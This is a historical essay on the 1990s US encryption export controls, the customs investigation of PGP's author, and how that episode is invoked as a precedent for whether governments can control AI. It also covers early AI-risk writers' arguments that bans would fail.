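# The 1990s fight over encryption exports as a precedent for controlling AI

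## Encryption, export law and the PGP investigation

In the 1990s the United States government tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption was on the same export list as weapons, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Customs officers spent three years investigating a programmer whose free program had spread around the world. By 2000 the government had largely given up. People now cite the dispute, often called the Crypto Wars, as a precedent when they argue about whether governments can control artificial intelligence. Some conclude that no law can hold software back, while others reply that advanced AI depends on things that encryption never needed. Both sides take the history for granted, but parts of it are more complicated than this short version.

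### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A procedure called the algorithm does the scrambling, and the key, a string of bits (ones and zeros), determines how it scrambles a particular message. Experts usually publish and study the algorithm openly, and only the key has to stay secret.

For most of history, the sender and recipient of an encrypted message needed the same key, so one had to get it to the other without an eavesdropper seeing it. Governments could afford to send couriers to their embassies overseas. Phil Zimmermann, the programmer whom the customs officers investigated, described these couriers in *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) as men with satchels handcuffed to their wrists. Ordinary people had no such couriers, and cheap computers alone would not have given them a safe way to share keys, because an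 eavesdropper could intercept a key sent over a telephone line.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who have never met to write to each other privately. In their method, public-key encryption, each person publishes one key and keeps a second, mathematically related key secret. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message to that person, but only the secret key will unscramble it. Knowing the public key does not help an eavesdropper work out the secret one. *Doomed to Repeat History*, a 2015 New America policy paper on the period, dates the public argument over encryption from Diffie and Hellman's discovery.

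The keys also work in the opposite order. If she scrambles a message with her secret key, anyone can unscramble it with her public key, which proves that the message came from her and that nobody has altered it. Cryptographers call this a digital signature.

Public-key encryption is slow, so practical programs combine it with older, faster single-key encryption. PGP generates a new random key for each message, encrypts the message with that key, and then encrypts the key with the recipient's public key. The recipient uses their secret key to recover the message key and then decrypts the message with it.

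### Why key length matters

An eavesdropper who knows of no flaw in the algorithm can still try every key. The time this takes depends on the key length, measured in bits. There are 2^n possible keys of n bits, so each added bit doubles the work, and going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 65,536.

A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. It would take 2.3 years to try all of the roughly 7.2 × 10^16 56-bit keys, and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key. On average it would find the right key halfway through the search, which halves each time but makes no practical difference for 128-bit keys.

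Some machines of the period were faster than that, and others were slower. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of American cryptography policy, describes two successful attacks on 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, read an encrypted message from Netscape's web browser after searching for the key for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000 and tested 830,000 keys a second.

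Michael Wiener, of the Canadian firm Northern Telecom, presented one of the fastest designs in 1993. He had designed and tested a chip for searching 56-bit keys and could have it made for $10.50. He had not built the full machine, but Zimmermann told the Senate that a million-dollar version with 57,000 of these chips would try every key in seven hours. That works out to about 50 million keys a second for each chip.

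| Key length | At 830,000 keys a second (the student's computer) | At 1 billion keys a second | At 2.9 trillion keys a second (Wiener's design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 18 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2,750 years | 2.3 years | 7 hours |
| 128 bits | 10^25 years | 10^22 years | 4 × 10^18 years |

Encryption is strong if even a well-funded government cannot break it by trying every key. By that standard, a 128-bit key was strong and a 40-bit key was weak. The argument in the 1990s was often about 56-bit keys, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, IBM had finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. When the government asked for a standard cipher for its unclassified data, IBM reportedly submitted a 56-bit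 version after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness in the design. Critics noted that the agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had an interest in a key short enough for it to search, since American firms would sell the cipher abroad.

These figures apply to single-key ciphers. Public keys are much longer, because an attacker can try to calculate the secret key from the public one instead of testing every possible key. The export rules therefore set a separate limit for public keys, which was 512 bits for mass-market software.

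### How the export rules worked

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners. In the United States, the State Department licensed weapons under the Arms Export Control Act, using the Munitions List. The Commerce Department licensed goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Act, using the Commerce Control List. Until 1983 every cryptographic product was on the Munitions List, and the list's entry for cryptography remained broad after that. The State Department quoted the entry in a letter to an exporter as covering devices, software and components able to keep information secret, a description that fit programs for private email as well as military cipher machines.

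Export rules were much stricter for products on the Munitions List than for those on the Commerce Department's list. To export a Munitions List item, a company needed the State Department's specific approval. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on very general grounds, and did not have to consider whether foreign firms already sold the same thing. The NSA advised it on applications, and no court could review its licensing decisions. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign availability, and most items on its list needed no prior approval.

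An exporter could ask the State Department to rule that a product belonged on the Commerce list, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. In 1992 an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, made this ruling nearly automatic for mass-market programs that used either of two commercial ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys. The State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, the vendor returned the encrypted result, and the product qualified if the result matched the known answer. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

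Other exceptions were more generous. Products built only for banking could use keys of any length, and products that only checked identities or detected tampering moved to the Commerce list automatically. American-controlled firms abroad could usually get licences for encryption stronger than 40 bits, but this practice was informal and vendors could not count on it.

None of this limited what Americans could buy or use at home. A software company could therefore make a strong version for domestic customers and a weak one, known as export-grade, for everyone else. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops and put an export-grade version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Downloading was much easier than going to a shop, so the weak version became the more common one in the United States too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption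 module and left domestic users to replace it with a stronger one.

Officials gave the committee two reasons for the system. They wanted to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though they did not expect to prevent it for ever, and they used licence applications to learn in detail what American companies were building.

The government also used the export rules to promote key escrow, a scheme in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that the authorities can obtain it. The best-known example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 proposal for telephones. In August 1995 the administration offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were held in escrow.

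The State Department's definition of an export included disclosing technical data, including by speech, to a foreign person "whether in the United States or abroad", in the wording that the University of Nevada, Reno, gives in *Deemed exports*. The Commerce Department uses the term "deemed export" for giving controlled software or knowledge to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The department's current guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, exempts permanent residents and certain protected groups such as refugees. In the 1990s, a cryptographer could in principle need a licence to give a talk at an American conference with foreigners in the audience, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

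The export rules exempted information in the public domain. The government had applied this exemption to printed books, but it was less clear whether it also covered computer files. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, which the computer runs. Source code can be stored on a disk or printed on a page. The State Department refused to treat a disk of cryptographic source code as public-domain information, although it had allowed the export of a book containing essentially the same code.

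### The release of PGP

Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in the first half of 1991. It was a free program that brought public-key encryption to email on ordinary personal computers. He missed five mortgage payments while writing it.

Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because a Senate bill of that year, S. 266, contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read the traffic. He explained his reasons under penalty of perjury in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a 1996 statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the State Department. He feared that encryption would become illegal and wanted the public to have it first. He gave the program away so that it would spread widely and, in his phrase, "inoculate the body politic." The resolution failed shortly after the release.

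Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary* (2001) that he sent the program to two friends on 5 June 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists with users all over the world. Kelly Goen posted it to several dial-up bulletin boards around the country and to a newsgroup on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Usenet still distributed the file worldwide, because the label was only a note to readers. Zimmermann had thought it controlled where Usenet sent the file.

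Zimmermann had meant to leave the program alone after that and earn some money, but volunteers in several countries offered to improve it and adapt it to other computers. In September 1992 he and the volunteers released PGP 2.0, which had better cryptography and was available in about ten foreign languages. Later editions used the IDEA message cipher with a 128-bit key. Under the export practice of the time, a company would have been very unlikely to get a general licence to sell a product of that strength abroad.

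### The investigation

On 12 February 1993 a criminal investigator from the Customs Service in San Jose telephoned Zimmermann because she wanted to fly to Colorado and ask him how PGP had left the country. Zimmermann (1993) reported his answer in *PGP Customs investigation*, a message that circulated online. He said that he had not exported PGP, but that software on American internet sites can leak overseas. Customs agents visited him that month, according to Reason's *Code Blues*.

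The inquiry soon extended to two companies, which received grand jury subpoenas on 9 September 1993 for their records on the international distribution of PGP, as the New York Times reported in *Federal Inquiry on Software* (1993). The companies were ViaCrypt of Phoenix, which planned to sell a licensed version, and Austin Code Works in Texas, which sold a version for programmers to build into their own products.

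A month later Zimmermann testified before a House subcommittee considering the export rules. In his statement, *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann to Congress* (1993), he said that he was a target of the investigation and that his lawyer had advised him not to answer questions about it. He gave the example of a Boeing executive who takes his notebook computer to the Paris air show and uses PGP to write to his office in Seattle. Zimmermann asked whether treating that man as a possible federal criminal helped American competitiveness.

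In November 1994 customs officers stopped Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he came home from a speaking tour. He said in his declaration that they questioned him about the case without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one and they knew he had one. If convicted, he would have faced 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*.

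### The source code as a book

During the investigation, Zimmermann and MIT Press prepared to publish PGP's complete source code as a book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, in a typeface that a scanner could read. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the code into a working copy of PGP. Zimmermann's reasoning, given in the *Author's preface to the book* (1995), was that it would be politically difficult for the government to ban the export of something that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, another book that contained cryptographic source code.

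On 24 January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the munitions rules did not cover its book of PGP source code. After receiving no answer, the press wrote again to say it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, and it published the book in March. The State Department still had not replied when Zimmermann signed his declaration in 1996. He had heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on a response.

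In a footnote he later added to the preface, Zimmermann explained that he had thanked his foreign volunteers by name but left out Hal Finney, an American programmer who had worked on PGP 2.0, because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors. So the investigation had some effect on the people around PGP, even though the government had long been unable to control the program itself.

### A case without a ruling

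On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's office in northern California closed the investigation. In a two-sentence letter, the office said it would not prosecute Zimmermann over the posting of PGP to Usenet in June 1991. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, published the letter in *News Release* (1996). In a press statement, the office extended the decision to all other individuals and declined to give reasons.

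The prosecutor, William Keane, told newspapers that neither the law nor the policy had changed, and that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet should ask the State Department first. Declan McCullagh relayed these remarks in *Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996). Dubois also warned that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal.

Dubois could only guess at the reasons. Perhaps his client had broken no law, or perhaps the government feared a judge would rule that posting software on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Any of these would fit the facts, and the government has given no public explanation that would show which is right. No court ever decided whether putting a program on the internet inside the United States counts as exporting it, or whether the person who does so is responsible for what strangers then do with it. The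 PGP case therefore set no legal precedent, although people sometimes remember it as a legal victory over export control.

Zimmermann's own account has also changed on one point. While he faced possible prosecution, he described PGP as having spread by itself, and after the case closed Dubois told the Irish Times, in *Zimmermann case dropped*, that his client had never exported the program intentionally. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted it to spread all over the world but could not admit this at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. This does not contradict the story of the "US only" label, and he could have wanted the program to spread abroad without sending it there himself. But his testimony of 1993 and 1996 is therefore better evidence for dates and events than for what he hoped would happen.

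### From munitions to commerce, 1996 to 2000

The rules changed in stages after the case closed. In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that the Commerce Department would take over all commercial encryption. The transfer took effect on 6 December 1996, according to a later Federal Register notice, *Encryption Export Controls* (2010). On 30 December the State Department narrowed its own entry to encryption designed or adapted for military use (Federal Register, 1996). Commerce continued to require licences. A company could now export encryption of any key length if the product included key recovery, which is similar to escrow. It could export 56-bit encryption without key recovery if it promised to develop a recovery system within two years.

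The export rules did not cover printed material. In 1997 Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., printed the source code of its next version, and Gene Hoffman, one of its managers, arranged for a courier to take a copy out of the country. Hoffman tells the story in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020). Export officials called in the company's lawyer and told him two weeks later that selling a book was not illegal. Hoffman also writes that control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department a few months after this, but he must be misremembering, since the move came in 1996.

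In 1998 the administration allowed companies to export 56-bit products to all but a few countries without promising key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that it would loosen the controls much further, and the Commerce Department issued the rules on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to private individuals and firms everywhere except in seven countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. The new rules made it easier to publish source code, and the administration stopped requiring a licence for foreign nationals who worked on encryption for American firms in the United States.

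Many of the controls formally remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, still requires a licence for listed encryption items. Its regulation still gives President Clinton's 1996 reason, that the software is controlled for what it can do and not for any information it conveys. In practice, a standing permission called License Exception ENC covers most products. The law firm Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that encryption needs a licence for most destinations, but that the exception broadly removes the need to apply for one, in some cases on condition that the exporter files paperwork. Until 2021, programmers had to notify the government before publishing source code that used only standard cryptography. Companies that must submit a product for classification still have their requests reviewed at Fort Meade,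 the Maryland army base where the NSA has its headquarters.

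## The case that software cannot be contained

Many opponents of the export rules thought them unjust, but they also argued that the rules could not work, because governments cannot effectively restrict software that anyone can copy at almost no cost. People who bring up the Crypto Wars in arguments about AI usually have this second claim in mind. It concerns only what governments are able to do, so a person can accept it and still think the software dangerous.

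### Six premises

Different people contributed different parts of the argument. Together they come to six premises:

1. Copying a program costs almost nothing. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original.
2. One leak is enough. Once a single copy is abroad, people there can make the rest themselves.
3. The underlying mathematics is public. Anyone can learn from books and journals how the ciphers work.
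4. Foreigners can write the same program. A competent programmer with an ordinary computer can turn the published mathematics into working software.
5. The rules bind only those who obey them. Honest companies apply for licences, and criminals and spies do not.
6. Stricter enforcement would mean watching every computer, since any computer can store, copy, send or be used to write a program.

If all six hold, a government can stop its own companies from selling a program abroad, but it cannot keep the program from foreigners unless it polices computers in a way few democracies would accept.

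Premises 1 and 2 concern copying an existing program, premises 3 and 4 concern creating one, and premises 5 and 6 concern enforcement, which applies to both. For encryption, the difference between copying and creating hardly mattered, because a personal computer was enough for either. Even if the government had stopped every copy at the border, programmers abroad could have written their own. The difference matters much more for a technology that is easy to copy but expensive to create, and much of the later dispute about AI depends on it.

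### The cypherpunks

The bluntest statements came from the cypherpunks, a group of programmers and privacy activists who argued on an email list. At their founding meeting in September 1992, Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he had written in 1988. He predicted that people would soon do business over networks without learning each other's names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate. He thought faster computers would make this "essentially unstoppable" within ten years. He expected the state to resist by citing drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security, and he thought many of these worries were valid. He also expected anonymous markets for assassination and extortion, but he did not believe that any of this would halt the spread of the technology.

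May said little in his manifesto about why the state would fail. Eric Hughes, another cypherpunk, gave more of the reasoning in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993. He wrote that "software can't be destroyed", that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system, and that laws against cryptography reach "only so far as a nation's border and the arm of ...". These are the premises about copying, but Hughes was also describing a plan. The cypherpunks would disperse the software themselves by writing the code and giving it away to the whole world. PGP had spread in much the same way, through volunteers who posted and improved it.

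May (1996) later asked on the list how the government could forbid anyone to disclose information to foreigners if any large library or bookshop had it. Below his name, he added that national borders "aren't even speed bumps on the information superhighway."

### What Congress heard

People with no sympathy for crypto anarchy made similar arguments. On 12 October 1993, Zimmermann and Stephen Walker both testified before a House subcommittee. Walker had worked for the Defense Department for 22 years, some of them at the NSA, and now ran a security company, Trusted Information Systems. He spoke for the Software Publishers Association.

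Walker (1993) pointed out in *Testimony* that the government itself had published DES in 1977. It had meant the cipher for hardware only, but people all over the world soon had it as software. Zimmermann told the same hearing that he had written PGP from the open literature and that other people could and would have done the same. He compared trying to stop encryption to trying to "legislate the tides and the weather". His claim that others would have written it is a guess, but a plausible one, given how quickly foreign programmers joined the work on PGP 2.0.

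Chairman Sam Gejdenson opened a House hearing on cryptography export controls by saying that the NSA was trying "to control the uncontrollable". He said the agency itself acknowledged that anyone with a modem and a long-distance telephone line could send encryption software anywhere in the world. Ray Ozzie, who had developed the office program Lotus Notes, later used a laptop and a modem to show the members how to get DES encryption software from a site in Germany. According to *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls* (1993), they loved the demonstration.

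Walker also described how his company tried to comply when it offered an encrypted mail program on the internet to users in the United States and Canada. Before downloading it, users had to open a file containing a warning that anyone outside those countries would break American law by going further. The company kept changing the program's file name and gave the current name only in the warning, so nobody could skip it. It also blocked requests that plainly came from abroad, but it could not detect a foreigner with an account on an American computer. Walker had asked the State Department and the NSA whether this was acceptable but never got an official answer. Shops put similar warnings on boxed software, and he wondered whether the labels mainly helped foreign buyers find the right box.

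This relies on the fifth premise, which Zimmermann expressed to Reason magazine as "if privacy is outlawed, then only outlaws will have privacy."

The sixth premise is more of an inference from the others. Michael Froomkin came close to it in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, where he wrote that the internet makes restrictions on exporting information "nearly impossible to enforce". He added that governments could still make such information harder to use. This concession is important because a rule that only makes a program inconvenient may still keep most people from using it.

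### Code on a T-shirt

In March 1995 a five-line Perl program began to circulate among the cypherpunks. It carried out RSA, a widely used public-key encryption method. According to *Original version which started the trend* (1995), Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP 2.0, explained on the cypherpunks' list how it worked. Others then competed to shorten it. By December it was down to three lines, and people were putting it at the bottom of their emails, so in principle every message they sent abroad exported a munition. In *BIO-MUNITION*, Adam Back (1995) told the list about pictures of the code as a tattoo.

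RSA encryption code was also sold on a T-shirt. *Munition (RSA) Tshirt Testimonial* (1995), written by a buyer, describes a black shirt with the code in white on the front and a warning on the back that the shirt was a munition. The front also had the program as a barcode, which the buyer thought was too smudged to scan. A scannable barcode would have challenged the State Department's policy of letting printed code leave the country but not the same code on a disk.

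In March 1996 Peter Gutmann, a New Zealander who was coming to the United States for a conference, offered to wear a t-shirt printed with the RSA encryption program into the country, and possibly out again, as a test case. In *Test case for RSA t-shirts*, Gutmann (1996) said he could also bring a disk of cryptographic code or twenty pages of DES in barcodes. He had already made the offer elsewhere, with almost no response. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, has exhibited a French adaptation of the shirt that refers to France's own encryption law. Back (1998), in *RSA in perl illegal to export*, wrote that the program was one of the examples used by Peter Junger, a law professor who had sued over the export rules.

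The shirts illustrated the third premise, since the central method of public-key encryption is short enough to read in a few seconds. They are weaker evidence for the fourth, because the printed program relied on a calculator that came with Unix computers to do its arithmetic, and the user had to supply the keys. PGP also had to generate and store keys and combine RSA with a faster cipher, and Zimmermann took about six months to write it.

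### The industry's complaint

Software companies argued that if foreigners could get strong encryption anyway, the controls did nothing for national security and only sent customers to foreign firms. Walker said that American companies held 75 per cent of the world market for packaged software, and that most of them earned 35 to 40 per cent of their revenue from exports.

His best example came from his own company. The British Ministry of Defence was interested in its mail program, but the company could not export it because the program used DES and RSA. The company made a 40-bit version and got approval to export it, but found no customers, foreign or American. Eventually its British office hired local scientists to recreate the original program from the same public specifications. The company could then apparently import the British version into the United States, though it could not have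 exported the American one to Britain.

Another small firm had to turn down a European buyer and later heard that people were selling pirated copies of its software. It estimated the loss at $400,000. A larger manufacturer lost a $60 million sale of network equipment because its customer could not guarantee that only financial transactions would be encrypted.

The total loss is much less certain. Walker admitted that the evidence was anecdotal because most companies did not want to disclose their losses. The Business Software Alliance, another trade body, gave a figure of $6 billion to $9 billion. The hearing notes describe this as the size of the foreign market that the controls closed to American firms, but Reason reported the same range as the sales American companies stood to lose each year. These quantities differ because American firms would not have won every sale in an open market.

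### Counting foreign products

The administration had said that American firms were not losing business to foreign encryption products because there were none. In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association commissioned a survey to check this claim. By October the researchers had listed 264 foreign products from 21 countries, 123 of which used DES. They ordered several, which arrived within days. Walker demonstrated several foreign DES programs to the subcommittee by encrypting and decrypting a passage of Mozart, which sounded the same each time.

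His company kept the list going until December 1997. In 1999 a team at George Washington University updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999). The team posted requests for information on mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. In three weeks they found 149 products that were not on the 1997 list. In 2016 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues repeated the exercise because governments were considering laws to make companies build in a way for the police to read encrypted data. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) lists about 600 products suggested by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, plus others found in app stores and online lists.

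| Date of count | Researchers | Foreign products found |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | Software Publishers Association | 264 |
| December 1997 | Trusted Information Systems | 656 |
| May 1999 | Hoffman and colleagues | 805 |
| February 2016 | Schneier and colleagues | 546 |

These are all minimum figures. The 2016 survey also listed 304 American products. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free, and 34 per cent were open source, meaning that anyone could read and reuse the code. TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program in the survey, bears directly on the premises about copying. Its anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014, and at least three groups, in France, Germany and Tanzania, carried on with their own versions.

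The surveys show that foreigners could write encryption software, though a handful of good products would have been enough to establish that. They are much weaker evidence of quality. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm that at least 167 of their 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. They judged foreign and American products to be about equally good on average, drawing on products that Balenson's laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but they did not publish test results. Schneier and colleagues reached the same view partly from marketing material. Walker's Mozart demonstration showed that the foreign programs could recover what they had encrypted, but a program can do that and still choose its keys so badly that an attacker can guess them. In a 1996 joint study, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, the Commerce Department and the NSA warned that some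 foreign products might be less secure than their labels indicated and that customers had no way to tell.

The counts also ignore how widely each program was used, so one with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. The 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets, and Schneier and colleagues wrote twenty years later that the United States made the most widely used products. Officials had raised this objection as early as July 1993, when one told a government advisory board that the existence of foreign products was not enough and that someone had to measure their effect on the market. Walker complained that the Commerce Department never asked for such a measurement when it considered other goods.

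Some evidence shows that customers used foreign encryption, but it comes from individual firms. The German company Brokat began by selling stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. In 1998, a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Brokat and several other foreign firms mentioned the American restrictions in their advertising.

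The counts are harder to interpret because the controls may have created some of the products in them. Nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls, so Schneier and colleagues were wrong to write that the 1999 survey had shown the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for some of the 1999 work, which may also have influenced it.

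### The claim applied to AI

Marc Andreessen made much the same case about AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He had co-founded Netscape, which had to sell a browser with weak encryption abroad in the 1990s. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses and papers, rather than a rare material like plutonium, and that good free versions were already spreading. To stop the spread, a government would have to monitor and control all computers, and he thought a society that did so would not be worth protecting.

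After the American government moved in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey drew on the encryption precedent in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). They write that the controls of the 1990s failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. The usual lesson, they say, is that export controls have trouble containing anything people can copy at almost no cost. They think open-weight models raise the same problem. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Users can also train away its safeguards.

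Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments that fear losing access to American AI to keep their own lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models and the computers to run them, because no foreign government can switch those off.

They do not extend the argument to creating the most advanced models. On the trend they cite, a training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and they see only the United States and China on a credible path to building such models independently. Zimmermann could say that someone else would have written PGP because it took only published mathematics, a personal computer and some months of work. Andreessen's free courses can teach the mathematics, but they don't give students the data centre needed to train a frontier model.

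The fourth premise does hold for AI, but with a delay. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than ten million in 2026 because of better training methods and chips. They write that a determined state can always build last year's model.

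## How early writers on AI risk argued that a ban could not be enforced

Many early writers who feared AI concluded that no law could stop it. There is little evidence that they learned this from the failure of the encryption controls, although some of them knew the cypherpunks or were cypherpunks themselves. In the best-known early texts, they did not mention the encryption dispute when they explained why a ban would fail. They argued from competition between countries, the falling price of computers and the difficulty of getting the whole world to agree, and the precedent they usually chose was nuclear weapons. Encryption came up in 2003, when a supporter of regulation used it to argue that governments can suppress research, and again in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

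### People who belonged to both circles

In the 1990s a group of futurists called the Extropians ran an email list about AI, life extension and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP 2.0, and Perry Metzger, who later ran a list about cryptography, wrote for both this list and the cypherpunks' list. Wei Dai wrote a free library of encryption code, proposed an anonymous digital currency to the cypherpunks in 1998, and later wrote about AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong. Mark S. Miller, who works on secure programming languages, has also written about AI risk.

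The two groups had so many people in common that the futility claim could easily have passed from one to the other. Shared membership alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned from encryption to AI, so it is useful to check Miller's own writing. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. They expect the knowledge of how to build an AGI to "proliferate rapidly" even if the first one sits in a perfectly secure box, because other people will make their own and release them. This is the same premise as in the encryption debate, that foreigners can write the same program.

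Peterson and colleagues use Stuxnet, rather than encryption, as their example of software spreading. Once people understood how this sophisticated computer virus worked, less skilled attackers reused it. Encryption comes up when they describe Thinthread, a surveillance system William Binney started at the NSA. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. They want decentralised defences like this, along with much more secure operating systems. The paper came too late to have shaped the early debate.

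### Competition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

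Vernor Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the creation of machines more intelligent than humans. Even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

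Vinge's argument would apply even to a machine that nobody could copy, such as a warship, as long as rivals could build their own. He could not have been drawing on the failure of the export controls, which were in full force at the time. The customs investigator had first telephoned Zimmermann only a month earlier. Vinge gave no example of a real government that had tried to ban a technology and failed, and the only bans he mentioned came from fiction. His argument rests on a general expectation about rivalry, and it is weaker where there are few rivals and they all fear the same thing.

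He thought people still had some influence. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, who cannot stop it but can choose where it begins. He suggested more work on computers that extend human thinking, as an alternative route to superhuman intelligence. Later writers also hoped to steer a process they thought nobody could stop.

### Cheaper computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most detailed early argument against a ban in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute. The institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. The year before, the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop certain technologies because they are too dangerous.

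Yudkowsky thought a ban might work for cloning, because a country that dislikes cloning can be satisfied if it stays rare, expensive and secret. With AI or advanced nanotechnology, he argued, a single success anywhere could change the world, so a ban would have to stop every project in every country. He expected that, at best, the United States and most other countries would adopt one.

Yudkowsky argued that a ban on AI would fail in stages as computers improved. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, had held for decades, and he assumed that the more computing power researchers have, the less clever they need to be to create an AI. AI would first come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually someone might create it by accident. Preventing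 this would require halting the progress of computers everywhere. He invited anyone who thought that possible to start by persuading the world to give up nuclear weapons, which, unlike computers, have few or no civilian uses.

The lone hacker resembles Zimmermann, but PGP already ran on an ordinary personal computer when Zimmermann released it, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting that ordinary computers would one day be enough for AI. For that to happen, the price of computing has to fall faster than the most capable AI systems' need for it grows, and chipmakers have to keep selling to anyone.

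He had a separate objection to regulation, which would allow AI research but impose safety rules on it. To be useful, a rule would have to be one that a court could enforce objectively and that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed. He did not believe anyone could write such a rule. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into well-separated parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea can be forced to write code that looks modular, but it probably won't be. The rules simple enough to enforce would be crude prohibitions like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he expected to be unworkable.

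Yudkowsky doubted that officials could recognise a safe AI even if its makers showed it to them. The export controls never had this problem, since the State Department could check a 40-bit product with a simple test. Their difficulty was keeping programs inside the country. Yudkowsky did not draw his objection from encryption. His chapter on policy mentions encryption only as a safety feature, in a guideline for nanotechnology which says that a device that can copy itself should encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it. He gave this as an example of a rule that inspectors could check fairly easily.

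### Why delay looked dangerous

A person could still support a ban that some people would evade, because it might buy time. Eugene Leitl took roughly this view on the Extropians' list in April 2001. He wanted researchers to wait until everyone was ready, though he did not insist on relinquishment. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* that slowing down would increase the danger, because "rogue factions" would carry on in secret if responsible researchers stopped.

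He gave an example in which going ahead carefully carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. He assumed that a ban has a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk entirely, but that if it fails the risk rises to 60 per cent, because the wrong people are then doing the work. The risk with the ban is therefore 0.99 × 60 per cent, or 59.4 per cent, about three times as high as without it. He argued that people who find any risk of extinction intolerable will still choose the ban, because they treat a 20 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk as equally unacceptable.

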